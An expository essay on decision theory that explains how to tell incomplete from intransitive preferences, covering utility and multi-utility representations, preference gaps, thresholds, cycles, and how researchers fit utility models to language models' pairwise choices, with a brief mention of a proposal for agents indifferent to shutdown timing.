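# Telling incomplete preferences from intransitive ones when an AI's choices look incoherent

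## When one utility function can and cannot fit an agent's choices

A utility function assigns a number to each of an agent's options, with higher numbers for the options the agent prefers. Economists have long described consumers this way, and AI researchers now do the same with language models. They ask a model to choose one outcome from each of many pairs, then search for numbers that would account for its choices.

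Sometimes no utility function fits an agent's choices. The agent may have incomplete preferences, which means that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor rates the two as equal. Or it may have intransitive preferences, which in the simplest case form a cycle: the agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A researcher who sees only a list of choices can mistake one condition for the other.

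### Preference, completeness and transitivity

Formal treatments usually start from weak preference. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it considers X at least as good as Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* derives two other relations from this one. The agent strictly prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X. It is indifferent between them if it weakly prefers each to the other.

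In the remaining case, the agent regards neither option as at least as good as the other. An agent's preferences are complete if this never happens, so that for every two options it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A person who must pick one of five objects and knows which she likes best has no need to rank the other four, but completeness requires her to rank them too. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), many decision theorists do not think rationality requires completeness. They ask only that the agent's preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that the missing comparisons could be filled in without contradiction.

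Transitivity is the condition that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. It has critics, though a strong tradition, above all in economics, treats it as a precondition of rationality. Strict cycles violate it, and so do milder patterns. Suppose there are 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one more grain than the cup before. A drinker who cannot taste the difference a single grain makes is indifferent between neighbouring cups, yet she prefers the first cup to the last. Her preferences are intransitive, although only one comparison in the chain is strict.

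On a finite set of options, a utility function can represent an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive (Dean, 2015, *Choice, Preferences and Utility*). Such a function u satisfies u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when the agent considers X at least as good as Y.

Preferences that match a set of numbers must be complete and transitive, because any two numbers can be compared and their order is transitive. Conversely, if preferences are complete and transitive, we can score each option by counting the options it is at least as good as, including itself. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity X is also at least as good as everything that Y is at least as good as, so X scores no lower than Y. If X is not at least as good as Y, then by completeness Y is strictly better. Y's count then includes everything in X's count plus Y itself, so Y scores higher.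 Only the order of the scores matters, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 10, 500 represent the same ranking.

### Three options that no utility function fits

Take three options, A, A+ and B, where A+ is a slightly improved A. An agent reliably chooses A+ over A. It is unsettled between B and A, picking sometimes one and sometimes the other over repeated offers, and it is just as unsettled between B and A+. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) uses an ice cream example, in which A is mint, A+ is mint with chocolate chips and B is pistachio. A customer can prefer mint with chips to plain mint and still be torn between pistachio and either kind of mint.

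No utility function u can fit these preferences. The agent prefers A+ to A, so u(A+) > u(A). It prefers neither A nor B to the other, so u(A) = u(B), since it would prefer whichever had the higher number. For the same reason, u(B) = u(A+). But then u(A) = u(A+), which contradicts u(A+) > u(A).

Which condition fails depends on how we interpret the unsettled choices. If the agent is indifferent, in the formal sense, between B and each of the others, then A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A+. Transitivity then requires A to be at least as good as A+, which it isn't, so the preferences are complete but intransitive, as in the coffee example. If the agent instead has no comparison between B and the other two, its preferences are incomplete but don't violate transitivity. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley counts a lack of preference as indifference only if any improvement,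 however small, would turn it into a preference. A+ improves on A, but the agent still has no preference between A+ and B, so by that definition its preferences are incomplete.

A single utility function can fail to fit an agent's choices even when the model allows for random error. Suppose an evaluator offers each pair 100 times. The agent chooses A+ over A 99 times and splits evenly on the two pairs that include B. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard tool for such data, gives each option one score and makes the chance of choosing X over Y depend only on the difference between their scores. The even splits require three equal scores, but the 99 choices of A+ require a wide difference between A+ and A. The best fit puts B halfway between them. It predicts that A+ beats A about 81 times in 100 instead of 99, and that A+ beats B and B beats A about 68 times each instead of 50.

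A more flexible model can hide the problem. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) fits a Thurstonian model, which gives each option an average utility and a standard deviation, and lets the utilities vary at random from one comparison to the next. Suppose A has an average of 0 and A+ an average of 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, while B has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. The model then has A+ beating A 99% of the time and splits both comparisons with B about 52 to 48, which nearly matches the agent's choices. An option with a very large standard deviation may be one that the agent cannot compare with the rest, so a good fit to this kind of model is weak evidence that the agent's preferences are complete.

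### Three causes of a failed fit

A utility function can fail to fit an agent's choices because some comparisons are missing, as with B, or because the comparisons are intransitive. The clearest intransitive case is a strict cycle, in which the agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Fitting this cycle would require u(X) > u(Y) > u(Z) > u(X), which is impossible because no number is larger than itself.

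Plain error can also spoil a fit. An agent might have a perfectly sound ranking, X over Y over Z, and slip at random on one choice in five. If an evaluator asks about each pair once, the three answers will form a circle 16% of the time. Further questions would expose the slips, because the agent's majority choices would settle into the ranking. They would not settle the choice between B and A. (The causes can also combine, and an agent might switch among several sound rankings.)

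Researchers have long disputed how far error can explain people's inconsistent choices. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who observed in 1969 that people often answer the same question differently when asked again, and attributed this to momentary fluctuation. Cailloux and Destercke concede that such people could still be modelled with a complete ranking plus noise, but reply that some of the variation is systematic. One experiment compared a programme that cleans a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year with one that cleans it partly for $250,000. In a direct choice, 48% of 104 people chose the complete clean-up. The experimenters inferred the preferences of a separate group of 170 by asking what figure would make two programmes equally attractive, and only 12% of that group favoured the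 complete clean-up.

Random errors would not push a whole group in one direction like this. It is less clear that the shift shows a lack of preference, the conclusion Cailloux and Destercke draw from it and similar findings. People with a complete ranking and a consistent bias in one of the two procedures would produce the same figures.

### Why the cause matters for AI agents

The word "incoherent" obscures the difference between incomplete and intransitive preferences. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent when they are both complete and transitive, because such preferences lack internal contradiction. By that definition, the customer torn between mint and pistachio is as incoherent as someone whose preferences run in a circle, even though she doesn't contradict herself. An observer can still learn something true about her from her reliable choice of the chips, but can't recover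 a ranking of options that form a strict cycle.

Researchers who test language models have reached different conclusions. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, ask whether a model's moral choices could come from any ranking. Their test is based on transitivity, and they mention completeness, which a ranking also requires, only in a footnote. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, reject existing work's treatment of inconsistent choices as noise around one ranking. Their own experiments force the model to choose one option from every pair.

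The forced choice causes much of the difficulty. Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. They instructed the models to respond with only "A" or "B", so a model with no preference between two outcomes had no way to report that, and its arbitrary pick was recorded along with its firm ones.

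The term "completeness" can also cause confusion because papers measure it differently. Mazeika and colleagues use how decisively a model chooses as a proxy for completeness. But an agent that is indifferent between all its options has complete preferences by the standard definition, and it would never be decisive. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines perfect completeness as putting no probability on any answer except the labels offered. A model could meet that definition without having a settled preference between the outcomes the labels stand for.

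Some designers want agents with incomplete preferences. Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference about when they are shut down. If a utility function failed to fit such an agent's choices, that could mean the training worked, provided the failure came from missing preferences rather than cyclic ones. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues separately that an AI assistant must explicitly model the incompleteness of human preferences.

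### Preference as reliable choice

To apply these definitions to a machine, we have to decide what counts as a preference. Thornley writes that a preference for X over Y might involve a disposition to choose X, to feel happier at the prospect of X, to represent X as more rewarding, or to judge X better. Thornley's definition uses only the disposition to choose. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would reliably choose X when offered the two, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. The idea goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who suggested in 1938 that preference be defined by choice alone, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have mostly not gone that far.

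In this behavioural sense, an agent prefers one option to another only if it reliably chooses that option, so a single choice does not show a strict preference. Dean gives the example of a shopper who does not care whether a screwdriver has a red or a blue handle, and who buys a red one on one occasion and a blue one on another. If an observer sees only one choice from each set of options and can assume any amount of indifference, the hypothesis of utility maximisation rules nothing out, because an agent that is indifferent between everything could make any choices. Repeated offers solve this problem, because an agent that takes A+ over A every time counts as preferring A+.

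Weak preference is harder to translate into behaviour because no simple disposition to choose corresponds to "at least as good as". Thornley therefore starts from reliable choice and builds the other notions from it.

The behavioural sense of preference concerns an agent's choices and leaves its inner states open. Thornley does not claim that preference in the everyday sense is only behaviour. Chawla and colleagues likewise mean only that a language model behaves as if it had certain rankings, whatever the mechanism. In the comments under *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, a LessWrong post, one contributor distinguishes the preferences that an agent's choices reveal from those that go into its decision rule. These can differ. For example, a program might store a complete table of scores but flip a coin whenever two options differ in kind, and its choices would look just like those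 of an agent that cannot compare them. Similarly, a person's preferences may appear to have a gap even though the person would arrive at a complete ranking on reflection.

How much this matters depends on the question. Thornley, who wants agents that do not resist shutdown, cares only about what the agent does. A researcher who wants to know what a language model values needs more than its choices, because quite different processes inside the model could produce the same choices.

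## Preference gaps, mild sweetening and multi-utility representations

An agent that sometimes picks A and sometimes picks B may be indifferent between them, or it may have a preference gap (Thornley's term is "preferential gap"). The picks look the same in either case, so Thornley distinguishes the two by asking what would happen if one option became slightly better or slightly worse.

### Indifference and gaps

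A sweetening of an option is a change that the agent prefers to the original, and a souring is the reverse. Suppose a person may take either of two envelopes, each holding three $1 bills, and has no preference between them. She will prefer one envelope if someone adds a bill to it, and the other if someone instead removes a bill from the first. She was indifferent between the original envelopes by Thornley's definition, because any sweetening or souring of either would give her a preference.

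Thornley's contrasting case is a choice between a career as an accountant and one as a clown. At some pair of salaries, a person will probably have no preference between the two. Sweetening either option by a dollar won't create a preference, so her lack of preference is a gap. The definition requires only one sweetening or souring that makes no difference.

If an agent is indifferent between X and Y in Thornley's sense, then whatever it prefers to X it also prefers to Y, and whatever it ranks below X it also ranks below Y. This is true of the two envelopes but not of the two careers, because the clown's job with an extra dollar is better than the clown's job without it but not better than the accountant's.

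Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, define a gap more simply, as a case where the agent regards neither option as at least as good as the other. They describe some gaps as insensitive to mild sweetening. In these cases, the agent has no preference between A and B, and still has none when A is replaced by a slightly better version, A+, or B by a slightly better version, B+. The philosopher Joseph Raz called this insensitivity the "mark of incommensurability". Francis and Gustafsson's example is a choice between becoming a lawyer, which pays better, and becoming a poet, which is more fulfilling. A person with no precise way of trading money against fulfilment can have reasons for each career without preferring either.

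The two definitions give different results when an agent finds X and Y incomparable but would prefer whichever one was improved, however slightly. This is a gap under Francis and Gustafsson's definition and indifference under Thornley's. The agent's choices could not reveal the difference, so a behavioural definition can ignore it.

### Local and global gaps

An extra dollar wouldn't settle the choice between a career as an accountant and one as a clown, but an extra ten million dollars for the clown career probably would. A gap is local if a large enough sweetening or souring turns it into a preference, and global if none does.

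Local gaps come in different sizes. Francis and Gustafsson describe a job offer with three possible pay packages, which differ in salary and vacation. Suppose the recipient thinks a day of vacation is worth between $1,000 and $4,000 and has no more exact figure in mind. The table shows what each package is worth to her at the two ends of that range.

| Package | Salary | Vacation | Worth at $1,000 a day | Worth at $4,000 a day |
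|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $160,000 | 35 days | $195,000 | $300,000 |
| Long vacation | $100,000 | 55 days | $155,000 | $320,000 |
| High salary | $200,000 | 5 days | $205,000 | $220,000 |

If she prefers one package to another only when it is worth more across the whole range, she has a gap between the plain package and each of the others. Adding $1 to the plain salary leaves those gaps open. Adding $10,000 closes the gap with the high-salary package, because the plain package is then worth at least as much at every rate and more at all but the lowest. Closing the gap with the long-vacation package takes $20,000. So whether a sweetening counts as mild depends on how wide the gap is.

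A global gap has no such width. Thornley's shutdown proposal relies on global gaps between courses of events that end in shutdown at different times. Whether a gap is local or global also depends on what counts as a sweetening. Thornley counts anything the agent prefers to X as a sweetening of X, so the gap between X and Y is local if the agent prefers even one option to both of them.

### Representing gaps with several utility functions

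The woman with the job offer has, in effect, a different utility function for each value she might put on a day of vacation, and she prefers one option to another only when all of these functions rank the two the same way. A multi-utility representation generalises this idea. It is a set of utility functions such that X is at least as good as Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high a number as Y.

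The previous section showed that no single function fits an agent that prefers A+ to A and is unsettled between B and either of them. Two functions, u₁ and u₂, are enough. Write each option as a pair of numbers, with u₁ first:

- A = (2, 6)
- A+ = (3, 7)
- B = (6, 2)

A+ scores higher than A on both functions, so the agent prefers A+. B scores higher than A on u₁ and lower on u₂, so neither is at least as good as the other, and the same holds for B and A+. Raising A to (3, 7) was too mild an improvement to close the gap. Raising it to (6, 7) would close it, because A would then tie with B on u₁ and beat it on u₂. The agent strictly prefers one option to another only if at least one function ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. It is indifferent only if the two options tie on every function.

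The utility functions u₁ and u₂ sometimes represent two things the agent wants. Cailloux and Destercke report that methods for decisions with several criteria often start from two points of view and keep only the comparisons on which both agree. But having several objectives doesn't by itself create preference gaps. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, considers a consumer choosing between 3 apples and 4 oranges or 1 apple and 7 oranges. Neither bundle has more of both fruits. The consumer may still be exactly indifferent between them, in which case one utility function describes her preferences, or she may have a gap. We can't tell which from the fact that apples differ from oranges, because it depends on her preferences.

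### Which preferences have a multi-utility representation

A multi-utility representation requires preferences to be transitive, but not complete. In *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, Evren and Ok (2011) found that the requirements are surprisingly weak unless the set of functions has to be finite. Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon (2015), in *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders*, restate Evren and Ok's result that every preorder has a multi-utility representation. A preorder is a transitive relation in which each option is at least as good as itself.

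A short construction shows why. For each option Z, let the function u_Z give 1 to every option at least as good as Z and 0 to every other option. If X is at least as good as Y, then by transitivity none of these functions gives X a lower number than Y. If X is not at least as good as Y, then u_Y does give X a lower number, because it gives 1 to Y and 0 to X. This works even if the agent can't compare every pair of options.

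This construction uses one function per option, which is usually more than necessary. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) notes that the smallest number of rankings needed is the dimension of the order. For A, A+ and B, the dimension is two.

### Preferences over lotteries

An agent that acts under uncertainty needs preferences over lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. We want each function in the set to be an expected utility function, which values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. The functions u_Z need not have this form, so ensuring it requires further conditions on the preferences.

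Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that preferences can be represented by a set of expected utility functions if they satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness. Besides transitivity, the main axiom is independence. Lottery p must be at least as good as lottery q if and only if p mixed with a third lottery is at least as good as q mixed with that lottery in the same proportion. The preferences must also be continuous. If one sequence of lotteries approaches p, another approaches q, and each lottery in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then p must be at least as good as q. The theorem also requires the possible outcomes to form a compact metric space. Any finite set of outcomes qualifies, as does the set of all sums of money from zero to a million dollars.

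McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, asked how far the continuity condition can be relaxed. In the version they considered, if an agent prefers a mixture of X and Y to Z whenever the mixture gives X any weight, however small, then the agent must consider Y at least as good as Z. Together with independence, this condition guarantees a multi-utility representation when there are finitely many outcomes. In spaces of uncountable dimension, they constructed preferences that meet both conditions but have no such representation. Those cases don't arise when an evaluator tests an agent on lotteries over a fixed list of outcomes.

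Under these conditions, an agent can have preferences between lotteries even where it has preference gaps between their outcomes. For example, suppose B+ = (7, 3) joins the earlier options, and the agent can choose between two gambles on a fair coin. The first yields A on heads and B on tails, with expected utilities (4, 4). The second yields B+ on heads and A+ on tails, with expected utilities (5, 5). The agent prefers the second gamble, although it has no preference between A and B+ or between B and A+.

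Some philosophers think an agent may rationally lack a preference here, because it knows in advance that the second gamble won't give it anything it prefers to what the first would have given. Francis and Gustafsson disagree. In their career version, one gamble yields the lawyer's job on heads and the poet's on tails, while the other swaps the jobs and adds a dollar to each salary. Both gambles offer the same prospects of fulfilment, and the second offers slightly more money. Independence also favours the second gamble, because replacing A with A+ improves an even chance of A or B, and replacing B with B+ improves it again.

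The pay packages provide another example. An even chance of the long-vacation or the high-salary package offers an average of $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse than the plain package in both respects. The woman prefers the plain package to this gamble, even though she doesn't prefer it to either package she might win.

### One utility function that respects every strict preference

Long before the work on sets of functions, Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) showed how to keep a single function by requiring less of it. According to McCarthy and colleagues, Aumann found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". His example was a person who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the lottery when the chances are 25% coffee and 75% tea. The person is unwilling to name the exact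 point at which the preference switches.

If an agent prefers p to q, Aumann's utility function gives p the higher expected utility, and if the agent is indifferent, it gives them equal expected utility. But a higher expected utility doesn't imply a preference. Aumann assumed independence and a weak continuity condition, which requires that if the agent ranks Z below every mixture of X and Y that gives X some weight, it does not prefer Z to Y. In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that the paper's Theorem B was false as stated. He repaired it either by strengthening the continuity condition or by restricting the theorem to preferences defined by finitely many linear functions.

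On a finite set of options, one-way functions are easy to find. The previous section scored each option by counting the options it is at least as good as, including itself. When preferences are incomplete but transitive, an option still scores higher than any option it is strictly preferred to. Here A and B each score 1, and A+ scores 2. The scores correctly rank A+ above A, which is the agent's only strict preference, but they also rank A+ above B and A equal to B, two comparisons the agent doesn't make.

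Choosing a different one-way function only changes which comparisons we add. Suppose we take a weighted average of u₁ and u₂, with weight w on u₁. A then scores 6 − 4w, A+ scores 7 − 4w and B scores 2 + 4w. A+ beats A whatever the weight. If w is below 1/2, both versions of A beat B. If w is between 1/2 and 5/8, B falls between them, and if w is above 5/8, B beats both. B ties with A at 1/2 and with A+ at 5/8. Any one-way function replaces every gap with either a preference or a tie.

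A one-way function still has practical value. Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that maximising it never selects an option if the agent prefers another one on offer. But it can't show which other options the agent might also have chosen, or where the agent is undecided. An evaluator who checked it only against the agent's reliable choices would find no errors and could wrongly conclude that the agent's preferences were complete.

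A single function taken from a multi-utility set can have the opposite fault. The agent prefers (2, 7) to (2, 6), but u₁ gives them the same number, so maximising u₁ alone could select the worse one. Alcantud and colleagues prove that when there are countably many options, we can choose the set so that each of its functions respects every strict preference. They do this by adding positive multiples of a one-way function to the functions already in the set.

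### Why a strict cycle has no multi-utility representation

A multi-utility representation cannot capture cyclic preferences, however many functions it contains. If an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, every function u would have to satisfy u(X) ≥ u(Y) ≥ u(Z) ≥ u(X). Each function would then assign the same value to all three options, so the agent would be indifferent between X and Y, which contradicts its preference for X.

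The formal difference is that incomplete preferences have a multi-utility representation as long as they are transitive, while intransitive preferences never have one, even if they contain no strict cycle. For example, if the coffee drinker from the previous section is truly indifferent between neighbouring cups, every function must give the same number to all 1,000 cups, so none can account for her preference for the first over the last.

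The result depends on requiring all the functions to agree. If a majority of functions decides instead, rankings that are each transitive can together produce a cycle. Cailloux and Destercke give an example with three criteria and the options (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2). The first option beats the second on two of the three criteria, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. An agent that followed the majority of its criteria would have a strict preference cycle, while an agent that required all three to agree would have a preference gap between every pair of options.

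### One utility function with a threshold

An agent may also seem to have preference gaps because it has a single utility function but fails to notice small differences. The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce introduced the term "semiorder" for preferences of this kind. Such an agent prefers X to Y exactly when u(X) exceeds u(Y) by more than a fixed threshold t, the just-noticeable difference.

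Thornley's definition doesn't exclude such agents. Suppose the coffee drinker notices only differences of 50 grains of sugar or more. She has no preference between the first cup (no sugar) and the second (one grain). She prefers the first cup to the fifty-first (50 grains), so the fifty-first is a souring of the first. But the fifty-first has only 49 grains more than the second, so she has no preference between them. Her lack of preference between the first two cups therefore survives a souring, which makes it a gap by Thornley's definition, even though it arises only because she can't taste small differences.

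Choices among A, A+ and B can't rule out this explanation. If the threshold is 1 and A, B and A+ have the values 0, 0.6 and 1.2, the agent prefers A+ to A, because they differ by more than 1, and has no preference between B and either A or A+.

Suppose A+ is sweetened again to give A++, and the agent prefers A++ to A+ and A+ to A but has no preference between B and any of the three. A fixed threshold t cannot produce this pattern. Each of the two preferences requires a utility difference greater than t, so u(A++) must exceed u(A) by more than 2t. But the lack of preference involving B means that u(B) is at most t above u(A) and u(A++) is at most t above u(B), so u(A++) is at most 2t above u(A), which is a contradiction.

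We could avoid this contradiction by letting the threshold vary, so that the agent prefers X to Y when u(X) exceeds u(Y) + t(Y). We could give A, A+ and A++ the numbers 0, 1 and 2, each with a threshold of 0.5, and give B the number 0.4 and a threshold of 2. This is much like giving B a very large standard deviation, as we did with the Thurstonian model in the previous section. The agent then has no preference between B and any of the other three, because only B has a large threshold.

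Sweetening both sides also rules out varying thresholds. Suppose an agent can choose a singing career at a lower or higher salary (S1 or S2) or a law career at a lower or higher salary (L1 or L2). It prefers S2 to S1 and L2 to L1, but has no preference between either singing option and either law option.

Suppose one utility function with thresholds fits these preferences. The agent prefers S2 to S1 but does not prefer L2 to S1, so u(S2) is above u(S1) + t(S1) and u(L2) is not. Therefore u(S2) > u(L2). Likewise, the agent prefers L2 to L1 but does not prefer S2 to L1, so u(L2) > u(S2), which is a contradiction. The argument works even if the thresholds vary between options. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn showed that transitive strict preferences on a finite set fit one utility function with varying thresholds exactly when they don't contain this arrangement, which mathematicians write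 as 2+2.

Two utility functions fit the ladders easily:

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 3 |
| S2 | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | 3 | 1 |
| L2 | 4 | 2 |

Each function puts S2 above S1 and L2 above L1. But u₁ ranks both L options above both S options, and u₂ does the reverse, so no option on one ladder is at least as good as any option on the other. The ladders could also be endless if, for example, we added S3, S4 and so on, with u₁ values of 2.5, 2.75 and upwards, never reaching 3. The agent would still not prefer any S option to L1, so the gaps between the ladders would be global.

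This pattern is common, and it appears in Francis and Gustafsson's description of a gap that survives mild sweetening on either side. In their case, the agent prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has no preference between A and B, A+ and B, or A and B+. It also can't prefer A+ to B+, because by transitivity it would then prefer A+ to B. The same reasoning rules out a preference for B+ over A+. The options therefore form two ladders, with preferences within each ladder but none between them. The accountant and the clown also fit this pattern if adding a dollar to either one doesn't create a preference between them.

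### The objection from intransitive indifference

The two ladders exclude a utility function with thresholds, but a critic can still insist that the agent is indifferent. Wang's version of the sweetening argument shows what this critic would have to deny. A student of Jean-Paul Sartre must choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother, and he finds neither better. Suppose he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought. If the original options were equal, then by transitivity joining would now be better than staying at home. He still doesn't find it better, so Wang concludes that the original options were not equal.

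The argument depends on transitivity. The previous section raised the possibility that indifference is intransitive for A, A+ and B. A critic who accepts that possibility can say the student was indifferent both before and after the improvement. The critic can also say that an agent with two ladders is indifferent between every S option and every L option, which would explain its choices without a utility function or threshold.

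Thornley's definition doesn't answer the critic, because it guarantees that indifference is transitive. A critic who rejects transitivity will reject the definition too.

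## Genuine cycles, and cycles produced by forced choice

Preferences can be intransitive without being cyclic, so the critic who describes every gap as intransitive indifference is not claiming that the agent has cyclic preferences. A cycle in an agent's recorded choices may come from cyclic preferences, from a milder failure of transitivity, or from no failure at all.

### Three grades of intransitivity

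In the mildest case, strict preference is transitive but lack of preference is not. Economists call such preferences quasi-transitive, a term associated with Amartya Sen. Schenone (2024), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, gives the example of someone choosing between holidays in Amsterdam, Brussels and Korea. She always chooses Amsterdam over Brussels, but when the choice is between Korea and either city, she would take either option. If that means she finds the two options equally good, then Brussels is at least as good as Korea, and Korea is at least as good as Amsterdam, but Brussels is not at least as good as Amsterdam. This is the same pattern as A, B and A+. Offered all three, she would take Amsterdam or Korea and never Brussels.

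Strict preference can also fail to be transitive without forming a cycle. Suppose a shopper compares three laptops, a basic one at $600, a good one at $660 and an excellent one at $720. She ignores price differences below $100 and takes the better machine. When the difference is $100 or more, she cares about both price and quality and can't decide. She therefore prefers the excellent laptop to the good one and the good one to the basic one, but has no preference between the excellent one and the basic one. Her preferences are acyclic, because every strict preference favours the better machine, but they are not quasi-transitive.

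The most severe case is the strict cycle. Suppose the shopper instead lets price decide whenever two laptops differ in price by $100 or more. She then prefers the excellent laptop to the good one, the good one to the basic one, and the basic one to the excellent one. Tversky described a rule of this kind in 1969.

If an agent's preferences are acyclic and its options finite, there is at least one option to which it prefers nothing else. We can find one by starting with any option and repeatedly moving to one the agent prefers. Without a cycle, we never return to an earlier option, so we eventually stop. Schenone points out that a strict cycle can leave no such option. For each of the three laptops, there is another the shopper prefers, so if she refused to buy any laptop worse than another available one, she would have nothing to buy.

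The previous section showed that no set of utility functions can represent a strict cycle if all of them must agree. We can represent one by assigning a number to each pair of options instead of to each option. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2025) does this with a preference function r, where r(X, Y) is at least zero when the agent considers X at least as good as Y. An ordinary utility function is the special case in which r(X, Y) = u(X) − u(Y). For the laptops, we can set r to 1 for each of the shopper's three preferences and to −1 for the same pairs in reverse. The drawback is that knowing r for two of the pairs gives us no information about its value for the third.

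### Defences of cyclic preference

Some philosophers and economists think cyclic preferences can be rational, despite the best-known argument against them, which is that a trader could exploit anyone who has them. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, surveys several of their arguments, including the philosopher Larry Temkin's view that value may be "essentially comparative". On this view, an outcome has value only relative to a particular alternative.

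Arguments of this kind often use a long series of small steps. One such series consists of pains, each slightly milder than the one before but lasting twice as long. Many people would judge each pain worse than the one before, because doubling the duration seems to matter more than a slight drop in intensity. But if the series starts with an hour of agony and ends with a barely noticeable ache that lasts for many lifetimes, they might still prefer the ache, and their preferences would then form a cycle. A defender of the cycle can say that duration matters a lot when two pains are similar and much less when they are very different.

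Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, allows cycles for another reason. In this theory, people care how their outcome compares with what the rejected option would have given them. Suppose someone can choose between three lottery tickets, and a fair draw will produce a red, white or blue ball.

| Ticket | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | $10 | $20 | $30 |
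| G | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| H | $30 | $10 | $20 |

If she chooses F over G, she will miss out on $10 if the ball is red and $10 if it is white. If she chooses G over F, she will miss out on $20 if it is blue. If missing out on $20 feels more than twice as bad to her as missing out on $10, she prefers F to G. For the same reason, she prefers G to H and H to F, even though all three tickets offer an equal chance of $10, $20 or $30.

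A defender of transitivity can reply that we have described her options too coarsely. Winning $10 with F after rejecting G is a different experience from winning $10 with F after rejecting H. If we count these as separate outcomes, no option appears in two of the comparisons, and the cycle disappears. But if we may always redescribe options this way, no set of choices could violate transitivity. The reply therefore needs some limit on which differences between outcomes count.

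Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, discusses a related dispute. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared "prefers" with "longer than" and argued that we should interpret both as transitive if we can. The economist Paul Anand compared preference to matches between sports teams, where a low-ranked team may have the right players to beat the top team. Veit thinks there is no single correct theory of rationality to settle the matter, and that assuming transitivity is reasonable in some models and misleading in others.

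It is also unclear how often people have cyclic preferences. Aguiar and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Carlos Alós-Ferrer and coauthors that found evidence against transitive preferences even after allowing for random noise. But Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsider Tversky's data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences is lacking, partly because someone's most frequent choices between pairs of options can form a cycle even if her preferences don't.

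Temkin's judge and the lottery player have a preference between each pair of options, so their preferences are cyclic, not incomplete. The dispute over these defences is about whether those preferences are reasonable.

### Relabelling gaps as indifference

Suppose an agent's preferences are transitive but incomplete, and we call every gap a tie. We then count X as at least as good as Y whenever the agent does not strictly prefer Y to X. The new preferences are complete, because the agent can't strictly prefer X to Y and also Y to X. Relabelling doesn't change any strict preference, so strict preference is still transitive and the new preferences are quasi-transitive. They may not be fully transitive, as the case of A, B and A+ shows.

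Conversely, if an agent has complete and quasi-transitive preferences, we can delete every tie between different options, leaving strict preferences that are transitive but incomplete. Both descriptions predict the same pairwise choices. The agent reliably takes the option it strictly prefers, and may take either option when it has no strict preference. Neither description contains a strict cycle.

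Nishimura and Ok (2018) describe one agent with two preference relations. The first covers the choices the agent finds easy, and is transitive but possibly incomplete. The second covers every choice the agent makes when forced to, including the hard ones, and is complete but possibly intransitive.

Raleigh argues that hard cases such as A, B and A+ can't show by themselves whether preferences are incomplete or intransitive, because we infer incompleteness by assuming transitivity and intransitivity by assuming completeness. A third response, which Raleigh attributes to Donald Regan, is that a fully rational person would not have such preferences and would merely be uncertain which option was better. Raleigh's intuition weakly favours keeping transitivity. He also mentions a study by Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter suggesting that a significant majority of people would violate transitivity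 in hard cases, although this is evidence about how people judge, not how they should.

The economist Michael Mandler thinks it matters little whether we call gaps in preference "indifference" or "incompleteness", but he chooses "incompleteness" in the introduction to *Economics without Preferences* (Mandler, 2025). If we called the gaps indifference, every search for intransitive preferences would turn up harmless cases like A, B and A+, and we would have to separate them from the more serious cases of intransitive strict preference. A researcher who reports only that an agent "violates transitivity" has not said which kind of case was found.

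The label also affects whether we can complete the agent's preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses a condition called strong acyclicity, which rules out any circle of "at least as good as" judgements that contains a strict preference. An agent's preferences can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking exactly when they meet this condition. If the agent has gaps between B and the other two options, it makes no judgement about those pairs, so there is no circle. We could complete its preferences by ranking A+ first, B second and A third. If the agent is indifferent instead, no such ranking can respect all its judgements, because A is at least as good as B, B at least as good as A+, and A+ strictly better than A.

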